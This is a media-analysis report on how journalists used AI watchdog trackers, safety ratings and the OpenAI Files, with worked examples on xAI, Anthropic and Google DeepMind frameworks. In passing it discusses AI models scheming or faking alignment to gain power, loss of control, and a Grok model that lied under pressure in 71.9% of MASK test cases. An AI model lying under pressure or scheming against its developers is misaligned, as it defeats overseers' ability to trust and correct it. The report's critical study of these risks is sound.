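# How journalists used watchdog trackers, safety ratings and the OpenAI Files to report on AI companies

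## The groups, their publications and what counts as checking them

AI watchdog groups track what artificial intelligence companies promise about safety and publish what they find. Most are small nonprofits, and one is a website run by a single person. Some keep dated records of how a company's policies change, some grade companies, and some compile existing evidence about one company into a single publication. Journalists have based news stories on this material since 2024. A typical example is Forlini's *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Fortune, September 2026). OpenAI had committed to publishing risk assessments, including assessments of "loss of control", the danger that people can no longer steer or stop an AI system. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, compared that commitment with what OpenAI had published and said in Fortune that the assessments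 were missing.

Any reporter could make the same comparison, but it takes a lot of reading. Most of AI companies' safety promises are voluntary, and the companies spread them over many documents and revise them often.

### What the companies promise, and where

The main document is the safety framework, which states the dangerous capabilities a company tests its models for and what it will do if it finds them. Typical capabilities are helping a novice make a biological weapon, carrying out cyberattacks and automating AI research. The framework sets a threshold for each, and the company commits to adding safeguards, protecting the model more closely against theft or, as a last resort, stopping development if a model crosses it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by the evaluation group METR, found that twelve companies had such a document in December 2025. Eight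 of them had specified conditions for halting development.

AI companies use different names for their frontier safety frameworks. OpenAI has a "Preparedness Framework", Anthropic a "Responsible Scaling Policy" and Google DeepMind a "Frontier Safety Framework". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists several more names.

A system card is the report a company publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. Google calls it a "model card". The system card is the first place to look for signs that a company did what it promised in its framework.

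Many of the frameworks exist because of the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced that sixteen companies had agreed to publish a safety framework by the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later. The signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The commitments are voluntary, and a company may change its approach as the science develops if it publicly explains the change and its reasons. A company can therefore rewrite its framework without breaking the commitments, though it arguably breaks them if it does not disclose the change. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) found that, more than a year after the deadline, two signatories had no published framework: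 Mistral and Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.

Since January 2026, a California law, SB 53, has required large developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine at $1 million per violation but add that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. Gallagher complains in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, a 2026 article for the Midas Project, that the law lets each company decide most of what its framework contains and judge for itself whether it has followed it. The complaint is fair, and it explains why outsiders still check the companies.

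Gallagher also gives an example of how much reading a check can take. Google's framework commits the company to new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". On February 12, 2026, Google shipped an updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, which scored 84.6% on a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, a spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later added that Google had carried out further evaluations before launch. A week after the Deep Think update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card. Gallagher infers that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along, though this could be wrong. To notice the problem, a reader had to compare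 a framework, a benchmark score, two model cards and two answers from a press office.

Companies also revise their safety frameworks. Anthropic's used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds. The February 2026 version dropped that promise, as Transformer's *The end of voluntary pauses* reported in a week when most coverage of Anthropic was about its dispute with the Pentagon. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told the newsletter that Anthropic had hoped its unilateral commitments would lead to a treaty or legislation, which had not happened. Companies often give no reason for their revisions, and Stelling and colleagues point out that without change logs and justifications, an outsider cannot easily tell a sensible adaptation from a weakening.

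### Who does the compiling

Tyler Johnston founded and runs the Midas Project, a nonprofit. It announced itself in June 2024 with a pressure campaign against Cognition, a start-up selling an autonomous coding agent, which had published no safety policy that Johnston could find. He borrowed this approach from animal-welfare groups that had shamed food companies into giving up eggs from caged hens. The group's main ongoing publication is Watchtower, a dashboard that tracks changes to AI companies' safety policies and what the group considers violations of them.

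The Tech Oversight Project is a lobbying and campaigning nonprofit that targets large technology companies in general. It works on antitrust, online safety and privacy as well as AI, and its executive director is Sacha Haworth. Its *About Us* page describes its work as "research, rapid response, and aggressive media tactics". This report includes it only because of the OpenAI Files, which it released jointly with the Midas Project in June 2025.

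AI Lab Watch is one person's website. Zach Stein-Perlman launched it in spring 2024, without funding or an organisation, as a scorecard of what leading AI companies were doing about safety, and rebuilt it from scratch in 2025. In the announcement, *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, Stein-Perlman acknowledged doubts about the scores and described the site as mostly "a collection of information". The site was last updated in September 2025.

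SaferAI, a French nonprofit founded by Siméon Campos, scores companies' safety frameworks. It published its first ratings in October 2024 and a second round in July 2025, which Semafor covered in *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025). Campos said in *The EU Code of Practice* (2025) that SaferAI also advises governments and companies, and that it co-wrote the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. SaferAI's researchers later scored twelve frameworks, including G42's.

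The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit chaired by the physicist Max Tegmark, is the oldest and most prominent of the five groups. It works to reduce large-scale risks from technology and has long campaigned on AI. About twice a year it publishes the AI Safety Index, which gives letter grades to the leading AI companies. The institute collects the evidence, and a panel of outside experts assigns the grades. The fourth edition, published in July 2026, covered nine companies.

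These groups use one another's work. The 2026 index takes its criteria for safety frameworks from SaferAI and draws on SaferAI's evidence, though its own panel assigns the grades. It also uses AI Lab Watch's list of companies' technical safety research. If a reporter quotes SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute as two bodies that reached the same verdict on a company's framework, their agreement is some evidence for that verdict, but weaker evidence than if they had done their research separately.

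### Change logs, ratings and dossiers

A change log is a dated record of edits to a company's published policies. Whoever keeps it saves copies of a page at intervals and compares them. Each entry records a specific change, such as a sentence that was on the page in March but gone in April. A reporter can confirm the change in minutes by opening the two copies, and doesn't have to depend on the watchdog for them. Open Terms Archive, a public project, began saving the policies of generative AI providers in November 2025. It checks 56 documents from twelve services twice a day and offers the results to journalists, among others. Such an archive helps only with the documents it follows, and only from the day it began.

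A change log is usually newsworthy because of what the watchdog says about the edit, for instance that the new wording is weaker or that the company has broken its own policy. These are interpretations, and a company's lawyers may reasonably disagree with them. A claim that a company never published a promised report is also hard to check, because there is no document to consult. The reporter has to search for the report and then ask the company where it is.

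A rating is a score or grade that someone gives a company against a written list of criteria. AI Lab Watch, SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute all produce ratings. A rating is a judgement, and the rater may have misread or missed a document, applied a criterion oddly, or used the wrong criteria. SaferAI's researchers make the first two kinds of error fairly easy to check. For each of 780 combinations of company and criterion, Stelling and colleagues publish the score, the passages behind it and their reasoning, so that others can verify the judgement. The Future of Life Institute publishes its evidence but keeps each reviewer's grades confidential, so a reporter can check what the panel read, but it is much harder to check how the reviewers judged it.

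Reporters can't determine whether a rating's criteria are right by reading alone. Mistral, which came last in the July index, told Axios for *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) that the index penalises companies that release their models openly and leave customers to build in their own controls. Mistral may be wrong, but it was disputing the criteria themselves. To weigh that objection, a reporter would need to talk to someone who understands AI risk management and works for neither the rater nor the company.

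Even a correct rating does not show that a company is safe. SaferAI scores the commitments in a company's framework, and Stelling and colleagues warn that these may not match what the company does. The Future of Life Institute also looks at practice, but it relies mostly on what companies disclose and acknowledges that it "cannot independently verify individual company claims". A reporter could confirm every entry in either rating and still not know whether the company had run its tests properly.

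A dossier compiles existing documents, news reports and testimony about one company to support a conclusion. The OpenAI Files are the leading example. According to the Tech Oversight Project's press release, *The OpenAI Files Document Broken Promises, Safety Compromises, Conflicts of Interest* (2025), the Files draw on more than 200 sources, including testimony from dozens of former employees. The publishers use these sources to argue that OpenAI's planned restructuring would remove legal safeguards for the public, and they demand, among other things, that the company keep its caps on investors' profits.

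A dossier is an argument, and it can fail even if every item in it is accurate. To check one, a reporter has to trace the important items to where they first appeared, consider what the compilers left out, and decide whether what remains supports the conclusion. Tracing matters because much of a dossier is earlier journalism, so a newspaper that cites it may be indirectly citing another newspaper, or even its own old story. Ratings have a milder form of the same problem, since the Future of Life Institute counts news reports among its evidence.

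### Four levels of checking

A published story can be rated from 0 to 3 on how far it visibly tested a group's claim. The examples below use a fictional company, Northlake AI, and a fictional watchdog, Policy Ledger.

| Level | What the reporter visibly does | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Repeats the claim | "Northlake AI has dropped its promise to test for bioweapons risk, according to Policy Ledger." |
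| 1 | Asks the company | "A Northlake spokesperson said the company had moved the promise to another document." |
| 2 | Opens the underlying documents | "The promise appears in a copy of the policy from March 3 but not in the one now online, nor in the document Northlake pointed to." |
| 3 | Adds original reporting or outside experts | "Two former employees said Northlake stopped the tests in January, and a biosecurity researcher with no ties to Policy Ledger called that reckless." |

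A story's rating for each claim is the highest level it reaches on that claim, so the same article can be at level 2 on one claim and level 0 on another. A reporter may well open the documents without calling the company.

How much each level of checking establishes depends on the material. For a change log, level 2 nearly settles the matter, because the claim is about a document and the reporter has looked at it. For a rating, level 2 confirms the evidence but doesn't test the judgement. For a dossier, readers learn little about whether the conclusion holds until level 3. Level 1 varies the most, because a company's reply may expose a plain mistake or contain only an assurance that the company takes safety seriously, which doesn't test the claim. Telling readers that a watchdog campaigns for regulation, or who funds it, is useful but doesn't check the claim, so it doesn't raise the level.

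The scale is seriously limited because it records only the checks that a story mentions, and journalists do a lot of checking that they never mention. A reporter may have compared saved copies of a policy, found that the watchdog was right, and written only "according to Policy Ledger". An editor may have cut a line about a phone call made to check a claim. A story at Level 0 therefore mentions no check, but someone may still have made one.

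## Change logs and deadline trackers

Journalists have used two kinds of records kept by the Midas Project. Watchtower monitors documents that AI companies have published, while the Seoul tracker, from February 2025, monitored documents that companies had promised to publish by a set date.

### How an edit gets into a log

The first step in keeping a change log is choosing which pages to follow. For AI safety, the obvious choices are the companies' safety frameworks and the web pages where they list their voluntary promises. A program can save each page, compare it with the previous copy and mark any words that differ. Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab (2026) announced one such tool, Transparency Hub, which detects and downloads new versions of companies' policy documents and lets users compare them over time or between platforms. It also uses AI to check the quality of each capture, which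 is sensible because a page that only half loads can look as if the company has deleted half the text.

Someone then has to decide which differences are worth recording. Two early drafts of a framework from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the Grok models, illustrate this choice. xAI (2025) published the first draft on February 10. The version that xAI (2025) dated February 20 corrects a section number, which is too minor to record, and adds an exception to the rules on dangerous requests. In both versions, Grok was to apply extra safeguards to requests that might help someone commit mass violence or build weapons of mass destruction, unless the requests came from vetted users such as safety auditors. The second version also exempts requests for information that is "already readily and easily available, including by an internet search".

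A log entry on this edit would give the date, the two wordings and probably a comment, which would be hard to write because the exception can be read two ways. It arguably weakens the policy, since xAI decides what counts as readily available. But it is also defensible, because refusing to repeat what anyone can find with a search engine protects nobody. The document, which xAI still called the "first draft iteration", included no reason for the change.

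Gallagher, writing about Watchtower for the Midas Project, doesn't explain how the group captures pages or selects edits. Staff may well do some of this by hand, and the examples in the article go beyond what a program could find by comparing copies. Gallagher sorts the failures on Watchtower into evading, ignoring and changing the rules, and only the last category involves edits. Even in that category, one of the Anthropic examples is not an edit. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a new and much thinner document to satisfy the law, and kept its detailed Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary one. Software that checked the Responsible Scaling Policy for altered words would have missed the new document.

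The Midas Project says on its homepage that when it finds a company backtracking, it documents the gap and mobilises employees, customers and civil-society groups to press the company publicly until it adopts the safeguards. That aim also gives the group more reason to record weakened promises than strengthened ones, so its log could give a lopsided picture of how a company's policy has changed even if every entry is accurate.

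### The Seoul tracker

Tyler Johnston put his tracker online on February 10, 2025, the day the Paris summit opened and the Seoul commitments fell due. It covered the sixteen original signatories that the UK and South Korean governments had announced. Seven were large technology companies (Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta, IBM, Samsung and Naver), and seven were specialist AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Mistral, Cohere, Inflection AI and Zhipu). The other two were G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute.

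The tracker assessed each company's progress on what the group's homepage calls "five key components" of the commitment, and gave each company a letter grade. Johnston graded the quality of the commitments as written and, where he had evidence, how far the company had carried them out. He described the grades as one opinionated take and asked readers not to treat them too seriously. The tracker's deadline checks deserve more trust than its grades, because anyone can verify whether Samsung published a framework, while Anthropic's B- is Johnston's opinion.

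The Midas Project (2025) announced in a February 19 press release that ten of the sixteen companies, including Meta, Mistral and xAI, had left at least one component unfulfilled. Six companies got an F, and the highest grade was Anthropic's B-. The group found the risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. It credited many of the published policies for specifically addressing biological weapons, cyberattacks and deceptive alignment, where a model only pretends to share its developers' aims.

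A company could therefore keep the Seoul promise and still get a mediocre grade. Johnston wasn't sure that every company that appeared to have kept the promise had done so. Meta offered some of its security measures only as far as they were technically feasible and commercially practicable. Google wrote that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether other companies adopted similar ones. In the week the two policies came out, shortly before the deadline, Johnston asked whether a policy with such an escape clause really fulfils a commitment, given that a company will do what suits it anyway. He still saw some value in companies stating their intentions publicly, partly because lawmakers might later turn them into rules. His doubt seems well founded. If an escape clause cancels a promise, he may have counted too many companies as compliant in his own tracker.

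The finding that many signatories had published nothing remained true for a long time. In November 2025, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) reported that this was the case for eight of the signatories, who by then numbered twenty. The eight included all three Chinese signatories. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from December 2025, lists published policies from ten of the original sixteen companies. The missing six are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. These include both companies that the Future of Life Institute found without a framework in 2026.

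### xAI's missed deadline

xAI's draft of February 10 came out on the day of the Seoul deadline, but much of it was provisional. It applied only to "future models not currently in development", and so to no version of Grok that anyone could use. xAI named six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, among them a virology exam and a set of hacking challenges, and gave the threshold for each as "X%" with an example in brackets. For the virology exam the example was 15%, and the draft noted beside it that the best language models already scored 35.4%. xAI admitted that its plans for dealing with loss of control were "not yet fully developed". It also wrote: "We plan to release an updated version of this policy within three months."

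In May 2025 TechCrunch, crediting the Midas Project, reported that xAI had missed its own deadline for a final safety framework. A reporter can notice such a lapse by noting the deadline and checking the company's website on that date, and can confirm most of this claim in a minute by reading xAI's draft. The February 10 draft said that xAI planned to release an updated version within three months, or by May 10, which is a weaker commitment than promising a final one. The February 20 version repeated the three-month timeline, so the company could have argued that it had until May 20. Neither detail helps xAI much, because the update did not appear until August.

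In the meantime, xAI released a major model, Grok 4. In July, Nolan (2025) reported in Fortune that it had come out without a system card (*Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). The February draft might not have covered Grok 4 anyway, if xAI was already developing the model when it wrote the draft.

The framework that xAI (2025) finally published is dated August 20, three months after the company's own deadline and six months after the Seoul one. (Gallagher runs the two together and calls it six months past a "self-imposed deadline".) A log of the three versions would contain entries roughly like these:

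| Subject | February 10 | February 20 | August 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Future models not yet in development | No change | "AI models such as Grok" |
| Exceptions for dangerous requests | Vetted, highly trusted users | Adds information that is easy to find | Keeps both exceptions |
| Limits on biology, chemistry and hacking risks | "X%" on six tests, with examples | No change | No limits on those tests; the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries |
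| Limit on lying under pressure | "X%", for example under 50% | No change | Under 1 in 2 |
| Response to an imminent catastrophe | xAI "would immediately notify" law enforcement | No change | xAI "may notify" law enforcement if it decides this is warranted |

The August version is better in some respects, since it covers models that people use and replaces two sets of blanks with numbers. It is weaker in others, and readers would hardly notice the change from "would" to "may" without the earlier copy. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says the biggest difference is that the draft had thresholds for test results and the new policy has none. That is true of the six tests of dangerous knowledge and skill, but xAI did set one limit on restricted queries and another on lying.

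The limit on lying uses MASK, a test that compares a model's answer to a neutral question with its answer under pressure to lie. A model that lies 49% of the time passes, which is lenient for a rule meant to prevent loss of control. According to Gallagher, xAI exceeded the limit within a week by releasing Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. xAI argued that the limit didn't apply because the model was for coding. Gallagher replies that the danger of losing control is arguably greater with models that act on their own, as coding models often do. The sentence setting the limit makes no exception for coding models, so Gallagher has the stronger argument. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored just under the limit. Gallagher gives its "honesty rate" as 49%, but presumably means its dishonesty rate.

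On August 20, a deadline tracker would have marked xAI's entry as late but complete. A problem more serious than the missed deadline appeared a week later, but to see it, someone had to compare the new framework with a new model's test results.

### Other stories that used the records

In March 2025 the Midas Project posted on X that Anthropic had deleted from its website some commitments it had made to the Biden White House in 2023. These included promises to share information about managing AI risks and to research bias and discrimination. People of Color in Tech was among the outlets that covered the deletion, and it credited the group in *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website* (2025). The article gives the page's name and former title, and reports that other commitments, on AI-generated sexual images, were still there. It also quotes Anthropic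 co-founder Jack Clark's reply to the Midas Project's thread: "This isn't a change in substance and has caused some confusion".

The article is at level 0 on the deletion because the reporter doesn't mention contacting Anthropic or looking at an old copy of the page. Readers do get the company's answer, as they normally would at level 1, but only because Clark had already given it in public. The reporter also overstates that answer. The story says Clark explained that the removal was not intentional, but in the words it quotes, he says that the substance hadn't changed and that Anthropic was working on a fix. He could have said the same if someone had removed the text on purpose without foreseeing the reaction. Asking Anthropic could have cleared this up.

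Coverage of the Seoul tracker involved even less checking. The website Journal of Cyber Policy ran the Midas Project's press release in full, under the group's own headline. This is a pure case of level 0, and a reader who skipped the dateline and the contact details at the bottom could take it for a news report.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, also used the tracker in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025). The report is not journalism, but its readers include the officials who negotiate over such commitments. According to the report, six firms had fully met the commitments, four had partly complied and six had fallen short. These figures agree with the press release, in which ten companies came up short in some way. But ITU also stays at level 0. It attributes the count to a "civil society" tracker without naming the Midas Project, and its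 footnote gives only the tracker's title. It also leaves out the grades, the highest of which was a B-, and the tracker creator's doubts about what counts as compliance.

All three publications repeated claims that were fairly easy to test. The tracker's count depends on sixteen yes-or-no questions about public documents, plus some judgement about the components. A reporter could have looked for all sixteen frameworks in an afternoon and taken the main claim to level 2.

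### Why a company edits, and what it does afterwards

A reader can learn from a log that wording changed, but usually not why. In the frameworks it issued on December 31 (xAI, 2025) and June 30 (xAI, 2026), xAI explains that better hacking skills make some dangers more likely and not others. Its example of a danger that grows changed from "a rogue AI" in December to people using a model in a cyberattack in June. xAI may have come to take rogue AI less seriously, or an editor may have wanted a more concrete example. The two sentences don't show which, so a headline announcing that xAI had dropped its concern about rogue AI would go far beyond the evidence.

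Sometimes an insider explains why a company changed its policy. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, and Gallagher quotes an explanation from Holden Karnofsky, who had helped design the original policy. Karnofsky said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because admitting to a capability could force a ruinous slowdown. He added that he didn't think Anthropic had made unreasonable calls under this pressure. Readers may find his account honest or self-serving, but they learn something important about how the policy worked inside the company that they couldn't have learned by comparing the old and new texts.

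It is harder still to find out whether a company's conduct changed along with its words. Anthropic deleted its White House commitments in March 2025, and by July 2026 it had organised its commitments page by subject, on the grounds that its various voluntary commitments overlapped a good deal. That fits Clark's claim that the substance was the same, though the new layout also makes it harder for outsiders to follow any one promise. Neither change is evidence about what Anthropic's staff were doing. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in August 2025, scored sixteen companies on indicators of conduct, such as whether they report safety evaluations. Anthropic got 80%, second to OpenAI's 83%, which makes it less plausible that the company had abandoned the commitments. A single score can't settle whether Anthropic did less after March than before,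 and the study also cites Anthropic's own commitments page.

A company's conduct can also fall short of its policy when the policy's wording gets stronger. In February 2025 xAI wrote that it intended to put in place security that could stop a determined thief without state backing from stealing Grok. In August it wrote that it had done so for its critical model information. Someone keeping a change log would record this as progress. AI Lab Watch pointed out that, shortly afterwards, Musk said an engineer had taken a copy of xAI's entire code repository. It argues that this shouldn't have been possible if the security was as good as xAI claimed, since an outside thief could work through an insider. The argument is reasonable but not conclusive, because a company may guard its trained models more closely than its code.

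Reporters should be especially careful about counting log entries to compare companies, because a company that makes detailed promises gives a watchdog more to record than one that makes vague promises or none. Anthropic received the Seoul tracker's best grade, but Watchtower still lists it for weakening its policy. Mistral had not published a framework by the end of 2025, so Watchtower could not list it for weakening one.

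## Ratings from AI Lab Watch and SaferAI

A rating can avoid this problem, because the rater can give a low score to a company that has promised nothing, as SaferAI did in 2024 when it gave xAI 0 out of 5. SaferAI and AI Lab Watch each turned a long list of criteria into one number per company, but AI Lab Watch scored what companies were doing about safety, while SaferAI's 2025 percentages depend on the wording of the companies' safety frameworks.

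### How AI Lab Watch scored companies

Zach Stein-Perlman began with a list of actions an AI company could take to make its models safer, such as testing them for dangerous capabilities, publishing safety research and giving outside researchers deep access. He collected public information on what the companies were doing and scored them on criteria drawn from the list. He grouped the criteria into categories, then weighted the criteria and categories by how much they currently mattered for safety and how much they revealed about a company.

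He redid the content from scratch for the 2025 rebuild, so comparing 2024 and 2025 scores makes little sense. The new scorecard rated seven companies in seven categories, and Anthropic came first with 27%. The table below shows how to calculate that figure from the weights and scores that AI Lab Watch (2025) showed on July 13.

| Category | What the company should do | Weight | Anthropic's score | Points |
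|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Test models for dangerous capabilities | 27% | 44% | 11.88 |
| Scheming risk prevention | Prepare for models that fake good behaviour to gain power | 21% | 3% | 0.63 |
| Boosting safety research | Publish research and help outside researchers | 14% | 68% | 9.52 |
| Misuse prevention | Stop customers using models to cause catastrophes | 12% | 12% | 1.44 |
| Preparation for extreme security | Get ready to protect models from the most capable states | 12% | 3% | 0.36 |
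| Sharing information on risks | Report incidents, risks and capabilities | 8% | 35% | 2.80 |
| Planning | Plan for dangerous capabilities arriving soon | 6% | 14% | 0.84 |
| Total | | 100% | | 27.47 |

Google DeepMind got 21%, OpenAI 17%, Meta 5%, xAI and Microsoft 3% each, and DeepSeek 1%. The weights are debatable but have little effect on the top of the ranking. With equal weights, Anthropic would have 26%, Google DeepMind 20% and OpenAI 15%. The category scores matter more. Safety research accounts for 3.9 of Meta's 4.6 points, and no company got more than 8% for preventing scheming, which counts for about a fifth of the total.

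When he announced the rebuilt site, Stein-Perlman wrote that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and mostly saw the scorecard as a collection of information. In the comments on *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, one reader asked why, in that case, the site had so many numbers. He answered that they were much better than nothing, and that he knew of no good way to make them less prominent without losing their value. Another reader called the percentages guesswork and asked what 100%, 50% or 37% was supposed to mean. The question is fair, because 100% presumably means that a company does everything on the list, but 37% has no such plain meaning. On the site itself, Stein-Perlman described the scores and weights as "largely judgment calls" and said he endorsed the words more than the numbers.

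### Why reporters made little use of it

No news story seems to have been based on the AI Lab Watch scorecard, though a short or local one could easily have escaped notice. Other raters did use the site. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025) used its tracker of technical safety research as evidence for one of the index's six domains, and Stelling and colleagues compared their ranking with Stein-Perlman's. Readers of news stories about the institute's grades may therefore have relied on Stein-Perlman's work without seeing his name.

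The lack of coverage probably has several causes. Stein-Perlman updated the scorecard as he went along, so it was rarely news on any particular day, whereas SaferAI published dated editions. He had no organisation behind him to pitch the results to reporters. He also played down the percentages, which are the easiest part of a scorecard to put in a headline. A reporter would have needed several paragraphs to explain a category like scheming before saying who had done badly in it.

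In September 2025 Stein-Perlman posted a notice that he was no longer maintaining the site and might return to it or hand it over. The scores had changed slightly since July, with Meta and xAI each rising from 1% to 6% for risk assessment. Anyone who quotes the site now is quoting a 2025 judgement of companies that have since released many new models and rewritten several of their policies.

### SaferAI's first ratings and TIME's story

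The first edition of SaferAI's ratings, from October 2024, scored companies' risk management from 0 (non-existent) to 5 (strong). SaferAI's *Towards Quantitative AI Risk Management* describes three dimensions: whether a company searches systematically for risks, whether it states how much risk it will accept, and whether it has adequate plans to reduce the risks it finds.

The group thought the second dimension was the most important. It wanted companies to state acceptable risk in numbers, combining the likelihood and severity of a harm. It argues that a company that sets a capability threshold without giving such a number has still decided how much risk to accept, but outsiders can't see what it decided. One person might think a company's safeguards are too weak because a disaster that kills over a million people remains quite likely. Another might put the chance at 5% and find that acceptable,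 since holding back has risks too. More testing of the model won't settle their dispute, because they partly disagree about how much risk is tolerable.

TIME covered the ratings on the day they came out. In *Some Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Finds*, Chow (2024) reported that Anthropic led with 2.2, which SaferAI called "moderate". OpenAI and Google DeepMind were rated "weak", Meta and Mistral were rated "very weak", and xAI scored 0, the lowest possible score. SaferAI's founder, Siméon Campos, said this was because xAI had published almost nothing about risk management, and he hoped it would publish more within six months.

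The article includes no reply from any of the six companies and doesn't mention asking for one. It quotes the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who endorsed the rating system because companies shouldn't "grade their own homework". Bengio is an outside expert, but in the quote he supports the idea of rating companies and doesn't assess any particular score, so the story is at level 0 on the scores.

TIME also had to correct the story, which originally said that SaferAI had done its own "red teaming" (attacking a model to find its flaws). SaferAI had actually assessed the companies' red-teaming procedures. The mistake was serious because readers could have thought that SaferAI had tried to break Grok and succeeded. SaferAI had judged xAI's paperwork, and there was very little of it, so xAI would have scored 0 even if it had been doing careful safety work in private.

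### The 2025 percentages

For its second edition, in July 2025, SaferAI used 65 criteria and a scale from 0% to 100%. It added a fourth dimension, governance, which includes audits, board oversight and whistleblower protection. Each dimension counts for a quarter of the total. For each criterion, the researchers chose one of seven scores: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%.

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) lists SaferAI's scores for five companies in enough detail to show how Anthropic's risk identification score was calculated. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for justifying the ones it left out, an average of 30%. It got 0% for looking for unknown risks and 41% for risk modelling, which means working out how a model's abilities could lead to actual harm. These three scores are weighted 40%, 20% and 40%, so the total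 is 0.4 × 30 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 41, or about 28%. That contributes 7 points to Anthropic's overall score of 35%.

The arithmetic is simple, but it depends on complicated judgements. For example, Google DeepMind wrote that its safety cases and mitigations "may be updated if deemed necessary". Stelling and colleagues give the company 75% on one criterion for this sentence, because it explicitly mentions monitoring whether safeguards keep working. They also cite it as an example of the hedged phrasing that kept Google DeepMind's total below Meta's. Both judgements are defensible, but another rater could easily have scored the sentence at 25%.

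xAI's scores raise a bigger doubt. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), SaferAI gave xAI 75% for setting numerical risk thresholds, compared with 50% for Anthropic and 10% for Google DeepMind. The thresholds came from xAI's February draft, its only framework at the time. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that their criteria assess whether a commitment is present and not whether it is any good, and they point out that Grok 4, released that July, exceeded the draft's thresholds for hacking. A company could therefore score well for limits that its next model exceeded.

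The low totals are measured against what SaferAI describes as an aspirational benchmark, with criteria derived from industries such as nuclear power and aviation, which have had decades to develop their safety practices. Stelling and colleagues later calculated that a company would score 51% if it copied the best provision that any of the twelve companies had adopted on each criterion. Anthropic's 35% therefore looks better when compared with 51% than with 100%, though all the companies could be doing badly.

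### What TIME and Semafor did with them

Billy Perrigo covered SaferAI's ratings and the Future of Life Institute's new index in a TIME story on July 17, 2025. He reported SaferAI's scores as 35% for Anthropic, 33% for OpenAI, 22% for Meta, 20% for Google DeepMind and 18% for xAI, with no company rated above "weak". He also reported that Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored lower than in October 2024.

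Perrigo went further than Chow had. Google DeepMind sent TIME a statement, and Anthropic did not immediately respond to a request for comment, so the story is at level 1. It attributes Anthropic's decline partly to a policy change days before the company released its Claude 4 models. Anthropic had committed to having protections against insider threats, meaning theft by its own staff or others with access, by the time it released models that capable, and the change removed that commitment. Campos called this "very bad process". A reporter could have confirmed the change by comparing the two versions of the policy, but the article quotes neither.

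Google DeepMind said that it was committed to developing AI safely and that the two reports didn't take into account all of its safety efforts. It didn't dispute any individual score, but its criticism was true of SaferAI's ratings. SaferAI had decided to score companies' policies and leave out their research, which was the main limit of its method. Campos told TIME that Google DeepMind scored low despite doing some good safety research, because its policies contained few solid commitments.

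Right after explaining Google DeepMind's low score, the TIME story reports that the company had released its Gemini 2.5 model without sharing safety information, which Campos called an "egregious failure". The release couldn't have lowered the score, because the method considers only frameworks, but a reader could reasonably think it had. Stelling and colleagues cite a similar case, xAI's release of Grok 4 without a system card, as an example of conduct that their scores don't reflect.

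Semafor published a shorter item the next day. Its reporter interviewed Campos, described the scale and named two of the criteria, so readers learned a little more about how the ratings worked. Semafor reused the statement that Google DeepMind had given to TIME, which puts the item at level 0, although readers did get a company's reply. Semafor also wrongly said that SaferAI had run "the same analysis" on earlier frameworks in October 2024. The error matters for the item's claim that Meta had "leapfrogged" Google DeepMind. TIME did tell its readers that the method had become more detailed and that this explained some of the differences.

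Both outlets presented the Future of Life Institute's index as a separate study, and Semafor wrote that SaferAI's report "aligns with" it. Neither mentioned that the institute had taken its whole assessment of safety frameworks from SaferAI, though the institute said so in its own report.

### Whether Anthropic and Google DeepMind really got worse

Anthropic's score of 2.2 out of 5 equals 44%, so it appears to have lost nine percentage points in nine months. The table shows the 2024 scores on the same scale as the later ones. TIME reported Meta's earlier score as 14%, and Google DeepMind's is calculated from Semafor's statement that it scored twice as high as Meta.

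| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 44% | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | "Weak" | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | 14% | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | About 28% | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0% | 18% | 16% |

The first two columns aren't comparable because SaferAI changed its scale, its criteria and the documents it considered. In 2024 it considered all public documents, including system cards and published research, but in 2025 it considered only the frameworks. Stelling and colleagues give good reasons for this. A framework is a formal commitment, while a research paper may describe an experiment that the company has since abandoned. Large companies also publish more, which could earn them credit for volume. But the change was bound to hurt a company that did a lot of research and made few formal commitments. Google DeepMind fits that description well. AI Lab Watch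 gave it 56% for boosting safety research, second only to Anthropic. The fall in its SaferAI score from about 28% to 20% may be due entirely to the new method.
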